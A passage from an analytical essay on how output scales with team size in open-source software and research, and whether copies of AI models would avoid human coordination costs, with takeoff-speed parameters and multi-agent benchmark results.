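If μ is below 1, the largest contributor accounts for a substantial part of the total, and the total grows as c^(1/μ) too. With μ = 0.75, a group twice as large typically produces 2^(1/0.75) ≈ 2.5 times as much, because it is more likely to include an extraordinary contributor. This is a reason to keep a project open to many people, but it is not evidence that they make one another more productive.

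The Apache figures fit this second explanation poorly. Sornette and colleagues estimated μ at 0.92, with an error of about 0.1. That value predicts an exponent of about 1.1, but they measured 1.5.

Maillart and Sornette used the same extreme inequality to criticize Scholtes and colleagues for relying on averages. When μ is below 1, the average keeps rising as the sample grows. The mathematics is right, but the objection applies equally to the totals that Sornette and colleagues used, since a total is an average multiplied by the number of people. Their stronger objection was that Scholtes and colleagues had studied only large projects. Maillart and Sornette had found that the exponent falls as projects grow, to around 1 or below once 30 to 50 developers are active.

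In *Collaboration Drives Individual Productivity*, Murić, Abeliuk and colleagues (2019) counted the contributions of about two million GitHub users and 700,000 Wikipedia editors in the first three months of each project or article. (GitHub is the website where most open-source projects keep their code.) The GitHub groups had up to 20 members and the Wikipedia groups up to 70. Members of a two-person GitHub group made about 15 contributions each, and members of a ten-person group about 22 each, so the groups made about 30 and 220 in total. Total output grew faster than group size, with a size exponent of 1.28 on GitHub and 1.17 on Wikipedia. On GitHub, the advantage of size began to fade at about ten members.

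They also compared the same people across projects, to check whether large groups simply attracted the busiest developers. A GitHub user made about four more contributions for each additional collaborator in groups of one to six, but less than one more in groups of 15 to 20. This is a better test than comparing different people, but users choose where to spend their time, and a promising project attracts both more collaborators and more effort from each of them. And if developers neglect their own small projects to work on a popular one, that project gains without any increase in their total output.

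Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, tried to settle the dispute with a better sample. A random sample of GitHub projects would be almost all tiny ones, so they divided projects into ten size classes and drew similar numbers from most of them. This gave them 201 projects with 2 to 1,711 developers each. They measured output in eight ways over periods of 42 weeks.

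Output per developer fell with team size on every measure. The coefficients imply that total output grew as team size raised to a power between 0.66 and 0.80. But team size accounted for less than 15 percent of the variation, and among small teams, the most productive got thousands of times as much done per developer as the least productive.

Gote and colleagues then controlled for the number of colleagues whose code each developer edited and how much of the edited code belonged to someone else. The estimated loss grew, and doubling a team now cut output per head by 22 to 30 percent (exponents of 0.48 to 0.64). These lower exponents are harder to interpret because someone who writes more code will usually edit more colleagues' code too, so holding the number of colleagues constant partly holds output constant. The range of 0.66 to 0.80 is more relevant to a manager who wants to know what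 happens when a team grows.

They also suggested how a study could mistakenly find that productivity rises with team size. Developers who edit the code of many colleagues tend to be more productive, and among small teams the number of such colleagues rises with team size. A sample made up mostly of small teams can therefore make size look beneficial, even if productivity falls with size among teams whose members edit the code of the same number of colleagues.

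### Why the methods disagree

In *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Gut and Goldman (2024) tested whether the choice of projects caused the disagreement by reconstructing both teams' methods and applying each to the other team's projects. If it did, each method should give the other team's answer. They found that the two samples had only three projects in common.

| Method | Projects with an exponent above 1, in the 2014 sample | Projects with an exponent above 1, in the 58-project sample |
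|---|---|---|
| Five-day windows, as published | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Five-day windows, keeping all results | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
| 295-day teams, as published | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
| 295-day teams, without the first 330 days | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

The method affected the results much more than the sample did. The five-day method still showed superlinear output in 55 of the 58 large projects that Scholtes and colleagues had chosen.

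Gut and Goldman identified a flaw in each method. They could reproduce the 2014 results only by discarding every 250-day period with weak statistical evidence that the exponent differed from zero. Exponents near zero are most likely to fail that test, so the filter removed many low values and raised the average. The other method was sensitive to a project's first months. Developers often write code privately, then upload it all when they make a project public. This appears in the record as an enormous output from a very small team and makes the later, larger team look unproductive.

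Correcting both flaws and using all the projects narrowed the gap between the shares of superlinear projects from the published 99 percentage points to 49.

Gut and Goldman left open whether the lengths of the time windows explain part of the rest. A simple calculation suggests they could explain a good deal of it, because the windows determine who counts as a team member.

In a hypothetical project with ten permanent developers, each makes an average of half a commit per five-day window in quiet periods and two before a release, all at random moments. In a quiet window, about four developers will be active and the team will make five commits. In a busy window, about nine will be active and the team will make 20. Output quadruples while the number of active developers slightly more than doubles, which gives a size exponent of about 1.8, even though nobody has joined the project or helped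 anyone else.

A long window can create the opposite illusion. Suppose ten permanent developers make 100 commits a week in total, and visitors each make two commits in a single week and never return. With one new visitor a week, a 42-week window includes 52 developers, and weekly output is 102 commits. With three new visitors a week, the window includes 136 developers, but weekly output is only 106 commits. The exponent is about 0.04, although the visitors have not slowed anyone down. Scholtes and colleagues checked that their result held without people who had committed only once, but that check would not remove these visitors, who each commit twice.

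The published exponents follow the pattern one would expect from these examples.

| Study | Who counts as a member | Size exponent for total output |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette and colleagues | Anyone who commits within 5 days | 1.33 |
| Murić and colleagues | Anyone who contributes within the first 3 months | 1.28 on GitHub |
| Gote and colleagues | Anyone who changes code within 42 weeks | 0.66 to 0.80 |
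| Scholtes and colleagues | Anyone who commits within 295 days | 0.14 to 0.25 |

The studies also differ in other ways, so the windows may not explain the whole pattern. Still, neither the highest nor the lowest figure is a good guide to a company, where the payroll determines who is on the team. The exponents of 0.66 to 0.80 come from the most carefully chosen sample, but visitors probably lower them too.

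### What commits and lines of code measure

Even with an agreed definition of the team, commit counts are an imperfect measure of useful work. A lone developer can save a week's changes in a single commit, while a developer with colleagues has good reason to commit small pieces often, so that nobody else does the same work or builds on an outdated version. Sornette and colleagues listed this incentive to share early among the reasons for their superlinear result. But sharing early is a form of coordination, so some coordination overhead can appear as additional output in commit counts.

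Counting lines of code avoids this problem but can make an improvement look like lost output, as when a good programmer replaces two long functions with one short one. Gote and colleagues give such an example and count the reduction as productive work by measuring the size of the change, whether the code grows or shrinks. Most of their eight measures correlated above 0.9 when averaged over whole teams, so results depend little on which of these measures a researcher chooses. However, a team that writes 10,000 lines and later deletes them scores well on all of them, so the agreement does not show that any of these measures captures value.

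Function points, which count what a program does for its users, are a closer measure of output. Gut and Goldman describe an analysis by Lavazza and colleagues that used them to study company projects. After discarding more than half of the records because of poor data, the researchers mostly could not establish economies or diseconomies of scale, but they did find economies for projects in Java and Visual Basic and diseconomies for those in PL/I, an older language. Two reviews of the wider literature, together covering more than 200 publications, concluded that larger teams slightly or moderately reduce productivity.

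Records of changes also omit most of the time people spend talking. Romero, Huttenlocher and Kleinberg (2015), in *Coordination and Efficiency in Decentralized Collaboration*, estimated that time from comments on GitHub and from the discussion pages behind Wikipedia articles. They concluded that extra coordination is most useful when many people share a small task, and most wasteful when a few people share a large one. But these comments include only written discussion on the site, so the estimate misses phone calls, even those that save a lot of work.

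Gote, Scholtes and Schweitzer (2019), in *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net*, looked for coordination overhead in code edits. Their program identifies who last wrote each line that a developer changes, which separates edits to the developer's own code from edits to other people's. Their data on six large open-source projects supported the view that coordination is a major cause of the Ringelmann effect in software. The later study of 201 projects also found lower productivity in teams whose members edited more of one another's code. But unfamiliar code takes longer to change even if its author left years ago, so some of the lost productivity comes from learning an old program rather than from the size of the current team.

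The software that extracts the records can also affect results. Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!...I did it again*, repeated three studies of software projects with four extraction tools. The broad conclusions of two studies held with every tool, but the third study's measurements differed enough between tools to change its conclusion.

These records can't isolate the effect of size. Projects grow because they are useful, well led or easy to join, and any of these may affect productivity directly. To isolate it, researchers would have to add developers to randomly chosen projects and track the results, but this is expensive and few project leaders would accept it.

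### The size exponent for research as a whole

Economists use a size exponent for the whole of research too. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed a model of economic growth in which the number of new ideas per year is

new ideas = δ × L^λ × A^φ

Here L is the number of researchers and A is the stock of existing ideas. The constant δ (delta) sets the units. The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if earlier discoveries make later ones easier, and negative if researchers have already found the easy ones. The exponent λ describes the effect of more people searching at the same time. Jones assumed it might be below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes".

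This λ falls when researchers duplicate each other's work, which is a different problem from the overhead of working in a team. Two rival laboratories may race to make the same discovery without ever communicating. Their duplication comes from too little coordination, so sharing plans could raise λ, though the time spent sharing would be overhead.

Long-run growth says surprisingly little about λ. If ideas and researchers both grow at constant rates, the formula requires

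growth rate of ideas = λ / (1 − φ) × growth rate of researchers

Suppose the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year and the stock of ideas by 1 percent. Then λ/(1 − φ) is 1/4, but many pairs of λ and φ give that ratio.

| λ | φ | Effect on new ideas per year if the number of researchers suddenly rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 10 times as many |
| 0.5 | −1 | 3.2 times as many |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1.8 times as many |

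All three pairs fit the same history exactly, but they imply very different results from a sudden increase in researchers. To tell them apart, economists would need large, abrupt changes in the number of researchers that were unrelated to how promising the research was. Such changes are rare because governments and companies usually hire more researchers when a field looks promising. This timing makes the extra people seem more productive than they are.

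Economists often assume a value for λ. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb started with λ = 1 and found that doubling the density of transistors on a computer chip required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. With λ = 1, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 18. With λ = 0.5, 18 times as many researchers would do only about 4.2 times as much effective research, so productivity has fallen by a factor of 4.2 and crowding accounts for the rest.

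Patents offer a more direct estimate. In a 1993 article, Samuel Kortum reported estimates of roughly 0.1 to 0.6 for how strongly patents respond to research spending. But companies patent only some of their inventions, and the share varies over time and between firms. Spending is also an imperfect measure of the number of researchers, since part of a larger budget may go to higher salaries. The evidence is compatible with substantial crowding but does not narrow λ enough for a confident forecast.

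### Large and small science teams

A single exponent also assumes that large and small groups produce the same kind of thing. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) tested this with more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They used citations to distinguish work that replaces earlier ideas from work that develops them. For a given paper, their disruption score is

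D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

where a is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only its references. If 50 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both and 30 cite only its references, the score is (50 − 20)/100 = 0.3. A score near 1 means that later researchers treat the paper as a new starting point. A negative score means that they usually cite it alongside the work it built on.

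Work became steadily less disruptive as teams grew. From teams of one to teams of 50, disruptiveness fell by 70 percentiles for papers, 50 for software and 30 for patents. Solo authors were about as likely as teams of five to write one of the most cited papers, but 72 percent more likely to write one of the most disruptive. Differences in topic explained only a small part of the pattern, which persisted when the same people moved between small and large teams.

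The score measures how researchers cite, which is not quite the same as how they think. A paper's score tends to fall when later papers cite its references, and a longer reference list gives them more chances to do so. Large teams' papers could therefore score lower partly because they have longer reference lists. Wu, Wang and Evans also did not assign people to teams at random. Scientists may form small teams to try an odd idea and large ones to carry out a plan everybody already accepts.

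Coordination could contribute to the pattern, since an unusual idea is easier to pursue when fewer people have to agree to it. But some research needs a large team, however hard it is to coordinate. The 2016 paper announcing the first detection of gravitational waves had about a thousand authors. The detection confirmed a prediction that Einstein had made alone a century earlier, but it required detectors that no small team could have built.

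## Which coordination costs copies of an AI would avoid

The thousand people who wrote the gravitational-wave paper each needed years of training, which they could pass on only by teaching. A trained AI model is a file, and a company can run as many copies as its computers allow. Several writers have argued that organizations made of these copies would avoid much of the coordination overhead that limits human ones. The argument is strong for training and some kinds of conflict, but weak for interdependent tasks.

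### The argument from copying

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) made the argument about emulations, programs that would mimic a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's job. Nobody has built one. An employer could save an emulation's state at regular intervals and, whenever a short task came up, start a fresh copy from the state in which it worked best. The employer would then delete the copy and give its computing power to the next one. For a longer job, the emulation would study the material first, and the employer would start further copies from its state after studying.

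Shulman thought this might multiply output several times on tasks that take less than an hour, because people spend much of the day tired, bored or distracted. An employer could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, test them all, and make the next generation from the best performer.

These methods work only if the workers accept deletion. Shulman used "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for its shared aims, and he expected competition to favour such groups. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he applied the idea to intelligent software in general.

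In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "collective superintelligence" for a system of many smaller minds that far outperforms any existing system. He thought a "copy clan", a group of identical programs with a common goal, would avoid the disagreements about purpose that slow large human groups. The economist Robin Hanson answered Shulman in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, and described an economy of emulations in *The Age of Em* (2016). Many workers in that economy are "spurs", copies that exist only for a task of a few hours.

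Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, applied the argument about emulations to the successors of today's language models. A company could run a million copies of its best engineer, or copy a whole team that had worked well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects. Patel, a technology podcast host, was only 25 percent sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work. All four writers reasoned about systems that did not exist, so their claims need checking against each source of overhead separately.

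### Training and context

Copying removes most of the ramp-up that Brooks worried about. In the earlier example, adding four newcomers to a team of four cut the remaining time from 3 months to 2.25. Copying the four veterans instead would give the manager eight experienced workers, who would finish in 1.5 months if the work divided evenly.

Training also costs less per worker, because a developer pays for it once and spreads the cost over all the copies. Patel concluded that it would make sense to give AI workers far more education than any person gets, such as doctorate-level knowledge of every relevant field. Managers could then divide work differently. People split a battleship's design by profession because nobody has forty years to master guns, armour, engines and hulls. A model trained in all four fields could design the forward turret together with the hull around it, so two specialists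 would no longer have to negotiate.

In Becker and Murphy's terms, copies would benefit less from specialization, so the best team might be smaller as well as easier to coordinate. But Patel expected much specialization to remain, because complex skills seem to take up a lot of a model's capacity.

A model's weights hold general skills but usually not last week's decisions about the turret, so each copy has to read those. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) gives a range of roughly 200,000 to a million tokens for what a model could consider at once, or hundreds of pages to a couple of thousand. The OS/360 workbook ran to more than 10,000 pages, so each copy would have seen only part of it, and someone would have had to choose which part.

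A developer can copy a loaded context along with the weights, much as the employer in Shulman's scenario saves an emulation that has studied the project. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, counted this among the main reasons why automated researchers may be easier to coordinate than people. New instances can start with the same weights and context, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of education. The advantage is greatest when all the copies need the same information. If one copy works on guns and another on engines, a shared context takes up space in each with pages that only the other needs.

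### Misunderstanding between copies

Patel expected copies to communicate through latent representations, the numbers a network computes internally, instead of through words. The result would be "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a paper from the research organization Forethought, listed a similar idea among the ways AI could surpass human learning. It estimated, with what it described as a fair amount of guesswork, that better communication between copies might be worth a factor of 3 to 10.

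Copies would probably communicate somewhat more accurately than people do, even in ordinary words. They have the same vocabulary and habits, so two copies that receive the same text will tend to interpret it alike. Bartlett's participants turned a drawing of an owl into a cat partly because each brought different expectations to it. In Williamson's model of control loss, even a small gain in accuracy would greatly increase the best size for a firm.

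People with identical training still misunderstand each other when they know different facts. A hull designer who hasn't heard that the turret moved will draw the wrong hull, even if she has the same training as the gun designer. Copies of an AI start to have different information as soon as they work on separate tasks. Someone then has to notice which facts the others need, and even a perfect communication channel doesn't help if the copy working on guns doesn't report that the turret moved.

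Every message also takes up computation and some of the receiving copy's limited context. If copies sent one another everything they had processed, they would have the same problem as Simon's foreign office, which had fast printers but more dispatches than anyone could read. Patel noted in a footnote that firms might still prefer to communicate in discrete tokens, because compressing a thought forces the sender to work out what matters. That is sensible, but compression leaves things out, so it is hard to reconcile with the promise of no miscommunication.

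### Effort and shared aims

Some human conflicts have no obvious counterpart among copies. A copy gains nothing by letting others work harder, and it doesn't hold up a project to get a larger share of the profits. Trammell added that AI models will presumably not be tempted to leave a laboratory and found a competitor. Patel concluded that an automated firm would have no internal principal-agent problem, meaning that every employee would pursue only the firm's interest.

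This conclusion needs more than identical model weights, because copies can share an aim that refers to whoever holds it. If every copy aims to "finish my part of the ship on time," the copy working on guns and the copy working on engines will have competing claims on the ship's weight. The two officials in Milwaukee quarrelled over playgrounds because each saw the whole through his own job, and copies with separate jobs might do the same. Developers could reduce the problem by training a model to put the whole ship first, but the agreement would then come from the training, and copying would only spread it. Copying would spread a mistaken aim just as well, and there would be no colleague with different values to object.

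Shulman thought that copies might drift apart as they had different experiences. He proposed testing a saved state thoroughly, letting each copy work for a limited time, and then replacing it with a fresh copy of the same state. He also thought that emulations might come to want solidarity among copies even if they started out selfish. If A splits into B and C and cares equally about both, A's wishes are best served when B and C care equally about each other.

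A reset copy loses whatever it learned on the job. If loading the project takes an hour, a copy that resets every eight hours spends 12.5 percent of its time loading, and one that resets every two hours spends half. The company could save a new state that includes the recent learning, but that would also save any change in values. So a company that wants copies with both long experience and identical aims would have to keep checking their aims, which is part of coordination overhead.

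Resets can make copies forget what they have learned, which no human organization can do with its members. Shulman imagined two distrustful states verifying a treaty through joint inspection teams made of copies from both sides. If the teams regularly returned to a saved state, neither government would need to fear that inspectors would carry its secrets home.

### Copied managers and central control

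One of Patel's examples is a copy of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Pichai can't oversee 200,000 employees himself, but copies of an "AI Sundar" could replace all 30,000 of the company's middle managers, set the strategy for every product and review every code change. All of this work would follow one vision, and the only limit would be the number of chips.

Copying a manager would shorten the queue at her desk. When 9.5 questions a day reached a manager who could answer 10, the mean time to an answer was two days. If two copies of her each receive half of the questions at random, each gets 4.75 a day, and the mean time falls to 1/(10 − 4.75) ≈ 0.19 days, or about an hour and a half. But the copies may make incompatible decisions, for example if one approves a heavier turret while the other approves a lighter hull. To prevent this, they have to tell each other what they have decided,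 and Gunther's coefficient κ measures the overhead of doing so.

Copies could have to read a very large amount to stay consistent with each other. Suppose 30,000 copies each make 20 decisions a day and record each one in 100 tokens. The day's record is 60 million tokens, 60 times what fits in a million-token context. If each copy reads only the decisions of the 50 others whose work affects its own, it needs 100,000 tokens, which fits easily. Copied managers can therefore stay consistent when the company's work divides into nearly separate parts, which is also the kind of company human managers find easiest to run.

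In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because much of the knowledge it needs is local, such as a shopkeeper's sense of what the neighbourhood will buy, and nobody can gather it all in one place. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argued that AI weakens this objection by turning more local knowledge into data that a central office can collect, and by increasing how much that office can process.

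Their model has N local managers and a headquarters that can process K of their units at a time. When headquarters directs a unit together with others, the value of additional effort is m times as high as when it works with that unit alone. Local autonomy, a, is the share of that value a manager could achieve without headquarters. If the managers are alike, central ownership produces more than local ownership whenever

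m > (N/K) × (1 + a(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten units and a = 0.5, central control is better only if coordination multiplies the value of effort by more than 3.2 when headquarters can process five units, or by more than 1.6 when it can process all ten. So more processing capacity favours central control, most of all where the units depend on one another and can do little alone.

The tendency is older than modern AI. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. The local manager's job was to carry out the plan. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also listed forces against the tendency. A rover on Mars can't wait many minutes for instructions, systems trained on past data fail in rare situations, and laws may require a person to decide. They expected such cases to become a smaller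 share of the economy.

The model, however, treats headquarters as a single party. If headquarters ran ten copies that each looked after one unit, it would have the capacity to process all ten. But the copies would still have to work out among themselves how the units fit together, and m comes from that step.

### Merging what copies have learned

Two people who have spent a year on different projects can't combine their memories. Patel imagined a central AI, a "mega-Sundar," that sends out specialized copies of itself and continually reabsorbs what they learn, so that every conversation with a customer improves the whole firm.

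AI systems can already share some of what they learn. Developers can train one model on records from many places. Patel gives the example of Tesla's driving software, which can learn from the records of millions of drivers. Agents can also write summaries for one another and share code and logs. Researchers have averaged the weights of several versions of a model trained on the same task with different settings, and the result was sometimes better than any single version.

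Other parts are conjecture. Patel suggested that a developer might edit a model's weights to add a specific insight, or that a central model might absorb the experience of millions of copies without losing any of it. He did not demonstrate either at close to that scale. Averaging versions of a model that learned the same task is also much easier than combining one copy's year of experience with guns and another's year with engines. If one copy has learned that customers want a cheaper product and another that they want a better one, somebody still has to find out which lesson applies where. If the central model absorbs a false lesson, every new copy starts with it.

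Copies also have to merge their work. In *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, gives the example of Claude Code, a programming agent whose instances can edit the same files and interfere with one another. Programmers can give each instance its own working version of the code or assign it different files, but then someone has to combine the results. Epoch AI argues that teams of agents offer large gains only on tasks whose parts need little shared context. It believes that most economically important tasks are of this kind, but acknowledges that the share is an open question. It also expects developers to train models to divide work and resolve conflicts, instead of relying on detailed written instructions as they have so far. Such training may lower coordination costs a good deal, but copies would still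 have to learn to coordinate.

### Correlated errors

Deutsch wanted two officials to read the same dispatch so that one could catch the other's mistake. Two copies of one official may both make the same mistake, so the similarity that makes copies easier to coordinate also makes them less useful as a check on one another.

A formula from statistics shows how much less useful. Suppose n advisers each estimate how many weeks a design will take. Each estimate has an error with variance v, and the errors of any two advisers have correlation ρ (rho), which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The sum of the errors contains n variances of size v and n(n − 1) covariances of size ρv. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average estimate, v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m unrelated estimates has variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent advisers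 that the n correlated ones are worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.2, a hundred copies are worth 100/20.8 ≈ 4.8 independent advisers.

| Copies | Worth at ρ = 0.05 | Worth at ρ = 0.2 | Worth at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 5 | 2 |

If the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ, no number of copies can do better than 1/ρ independent advisers of equal ability. At ρ = 0.2 that limit is five, so six independent advisers would give a better estimate than any number of copies. If a single adviser is typically wrong by 10 weeks, averaging the estimates of a hundred independent advisers reduces the error to 1 week, while averaging those of a hundred copies at ρ = 0.2 reduces it only to about 4.6 weeks.

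These values of ρ are illustrative, and the real value depends on the model and the question. People who attended the same schools also make correlated errors, so the fair comparison is between copies and an actual human team. The formula is only a rough guide for yes-or-no votes, and it applies only when everyone answers the same question. A hundred copies that each translate a different document still produce a hundred translations, although they may all mistranslate the same word.

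In research, copies that make similar errors often have similar ideas too. Trammell suggested that a hundred copies of Einstein might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. He considered the lack of diversity among current AI instances a severe limitation but not a permanent one, because developers can alter a neural network much more easily than a brain. Fine-tuning (further training on selected material) might eventually make a team of AIs more varied than a human team of the same size.

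Variety among the copies would bring back some of the coordination costs that copying removes, because agents that think differently also interpret messages differently. A company could choose for each task, using near-identical copies to produce a thousand engine drawings, where consistency matters most, and deliberately different ones to look for mistakes in the design.

### Number against speed

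Copying a model does not speed up steps that have to follow one another, but running it faster does. In the example used for Amdahl's law, one engineer needs 40 weeks to produce a set of drawings, and the work of the first two weeks cannot be divided among several engineers.

| Engineers | Speed of each | Weeks to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Human | 2.95 |
| 1,000,000 | Human | 2.00 |
| 1 | 20 times human | 2.00 |
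| 40 | 20 times human | 0.15 |

One engineer who works 20 times as fast matches a million at ordinary speed, without needing meetings. *How large of an army could you make*, an early blog estimate, illustrates the advantage of speed over numbers with a mathematical olympiad problem. A billion people with one second each could not solve it, but one person with a billion seconds, or about 31 years, should find it easy.

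The same post guessed that by 2050 the computers that had trained a human-level AI could run about a million copies at 100 times human speed. That guess was uncertain by several orders of magnitude, so the numbers are of little use now. The post's reasoning about speed holds up better. A language model produces each token through a series of calculations that must happen in order, about 19,000 steps by the post's estimate for Chinchilla, a model from 2022. Making the model some 10,000 times larger would add only about 4,250 steps, because most of the extra calculations can happen at the same time. A much larger model therefore need not think much more slowly, although real computers fall well short of this ideal.

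Thinking faster doesn't speed up the rest of the world. If one of the two sequential weeks is a test of a model hull in a water tank, 40 engineers at 20 times human speed need about 1.1 weeks instead of 0.15. Trammell gave the example of a robot factory whose owners want to double its productivity in ten minutes. No number of engineers could do this with today's tools, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably several times over. AI research has the same limit because a training run is a long series of calculations that must be done in order. More computers allow more runs at once, but only faster chips or other technical advances shorten each run.

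### The size exponent in forecasts of AI research

Forecasters who ask how quickly AI could improve itself have to estimate how much a million copies would speed up research. Most use the size exponent λ from Jones's growth model, in which having n times as many researchers speeds up research as much as having the original ones work n^λ times as fast. At λ = 0.7, doubling the number of researchers has the same effect as running the existing ones 2^0.7 ≈ 1.6 times as fast.

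| λ | A million copies count as |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 250 |
| 0.6 | 4,000 |
| 0.7 | 16,000 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 |

Raising the exponent from 0.4 to 0.7 multiplies the value of a million copies by 63. Tom Davidson used 0.7 in his 2023 model of how fast AI might transform the economy. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* provides a website where readers can enter their own parameters for that model. The Forethought paper used 0.6, though its authors acknowledged in a footnote that they were "not aware of good evidence about the value of this parameter." Some participants in the debate use 0.4 as a harsh penalty and trace it, without much certainty, to studies of software teams. Those studies could support widely different values, since the software exponents in the previous section range from 0.14 to 1.33.

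λ matters less when more of the new labour comes as speed rather than as extra workers. The Forethought paper considered a laboratory that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much thinking, but progress also needs experiments, and the computing power for them stays fixed. The paper therefore raised the contribution of labour to the power α = 0.5. With the penalty λ = 0.6 for adding workers, the 30-fold increase in number made progress 30^(0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 2.8 times as fast. The 30-fold increase in speed has no such penalty and multiplied the rate of progress by a further 30^0.5 ≈ 5.5, for a total factor of about 15.

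The same formula shows what would happen if the 900-fold increase came in other forms.

| New labour per human researcher | Speedup at λ = 0.4 | Speedup at λ = 0.6 | Speedup at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 AIs at human speed | 3.9 | 7.7 | 10.8 |
| 30 AIs at 30 times human speed | 10.8 | 15 | 18 |
| 1 AI at 900 times human speed | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The value of λ matters less to a forecaster who expects fast AIs than to one who expects many slow ones. The paper's final estimate of the initial speedup ranges from 2 to 32, with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest discoveries.

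Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on

r = λα/β

where β (beta) describes how quickly improvements become harder to find. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. The paper's median values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, which give r = 1.2. An earlier paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson also concentrated on r, because one can estimate it from history by comparing the growth of the research workforce with the growth in the quality of software. The starting point was data from Epoch AI on computer vision, in which efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. The Forethought paper then adjusted this figure several times, up to about 4 and back down to 1.2.

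History provides more evidence about r than about λ, for the reason given in the previous section. But that evidence comes from human researchers, and their r applies to copies only if copies have the same λ. With the other median values unchanged, r would fall to 0.8 if copies had a λ of 0.4, and progress would slow down. At a λ of 0.8, r would be 1.6 and progress would accelerate sharply. The paper's simulations leave out this connection because they draw r and the penalty for parallel work independently.

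Instant training, shared records and the absence of rivalry should raise λ for copies of an AI, but correlated ideas should lower it. A laboratory that runs a million copies of one model may get the same hundred proposals ten thousand times each. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so a human value of λ could be too high or too low for AI.

Trammell, who heads the economics team at Epoch AI, objected to the formula itself. With any constant λ above zero, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. At λ = 0.6, a hundred thousand times as many researchers would speed it up a thousandfold, and the robot factory really could double its productivity in ten minutes. He proposed that effective research is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or the tools for dividing, coordinating and recombining their work, which he called parallelization technology. If today's tools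 could keep only 10,000 copies usefully busy, a million copies would make progress 250 times as fast as one copy at λ = 0.6, instead of 4,000 times.

In his model, replacing people with AI could raise this ceiling a great deal, but only once. After that, the outcome depends on how quickly the tools improve. If they improve at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual forecasts hold. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology as a whole, progress still explodes, but later. If they improve just fast enough to sustain ordinary growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

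Trammell did not estimate which case applies, and his ceiling is as hard to measure from past data as λ is. He thought tools had historically improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit, in which case those data contain little information about the ceiling. He suggested instead that researchers give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed time.

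## How teams of AI agents perform as their number grows

Researchers have begun to run small versions of the experiment Trammell proposed. They give the same task to one AI agent and to a team of agents, then compare the results. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly plans, uses tools such as web search, and acts on what it finds. Most teams in controlled experiments have had fewer than ten agents, so the results provide little evidence about how a million copies would perform.

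Some of these experiments divide a fixed amount of computation among more agents to test whether a team uses it better than a single agent. Others add agents and let total computation grow, as when a manager hires more people for a late project. Only the experiments that add labour provide direct evidence about the size exponent λ.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the broadest comparison. The revised version of April 2026 covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, a type of task and a form of organization. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the nine models between December 2024 and September 2025. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

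The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. A centralized team has an orchestrator, an agent that assigns subtasks to the others, checks their work and combines it. In a decentralized team, all the agents debate one another until they agree. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but the other agents can also exchange messages.

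The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change when a team did the work. On financial analysis, for example, the orchestrator's team raised the rate from 34.9 to 63.1 percent, a relative gain of 80.8 percent.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Independent team | Team with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
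| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |

Debating teams did best on web research (+9.2 percent) and office tasks (+5.6 percent). Averaged over all tasks and types of team, performance fell by 0.3 percent.

Financial analysis divides well among agents. One agent studied news and regulation, another read company filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations, while the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent went through the sources one after another and didn't search widely enough.

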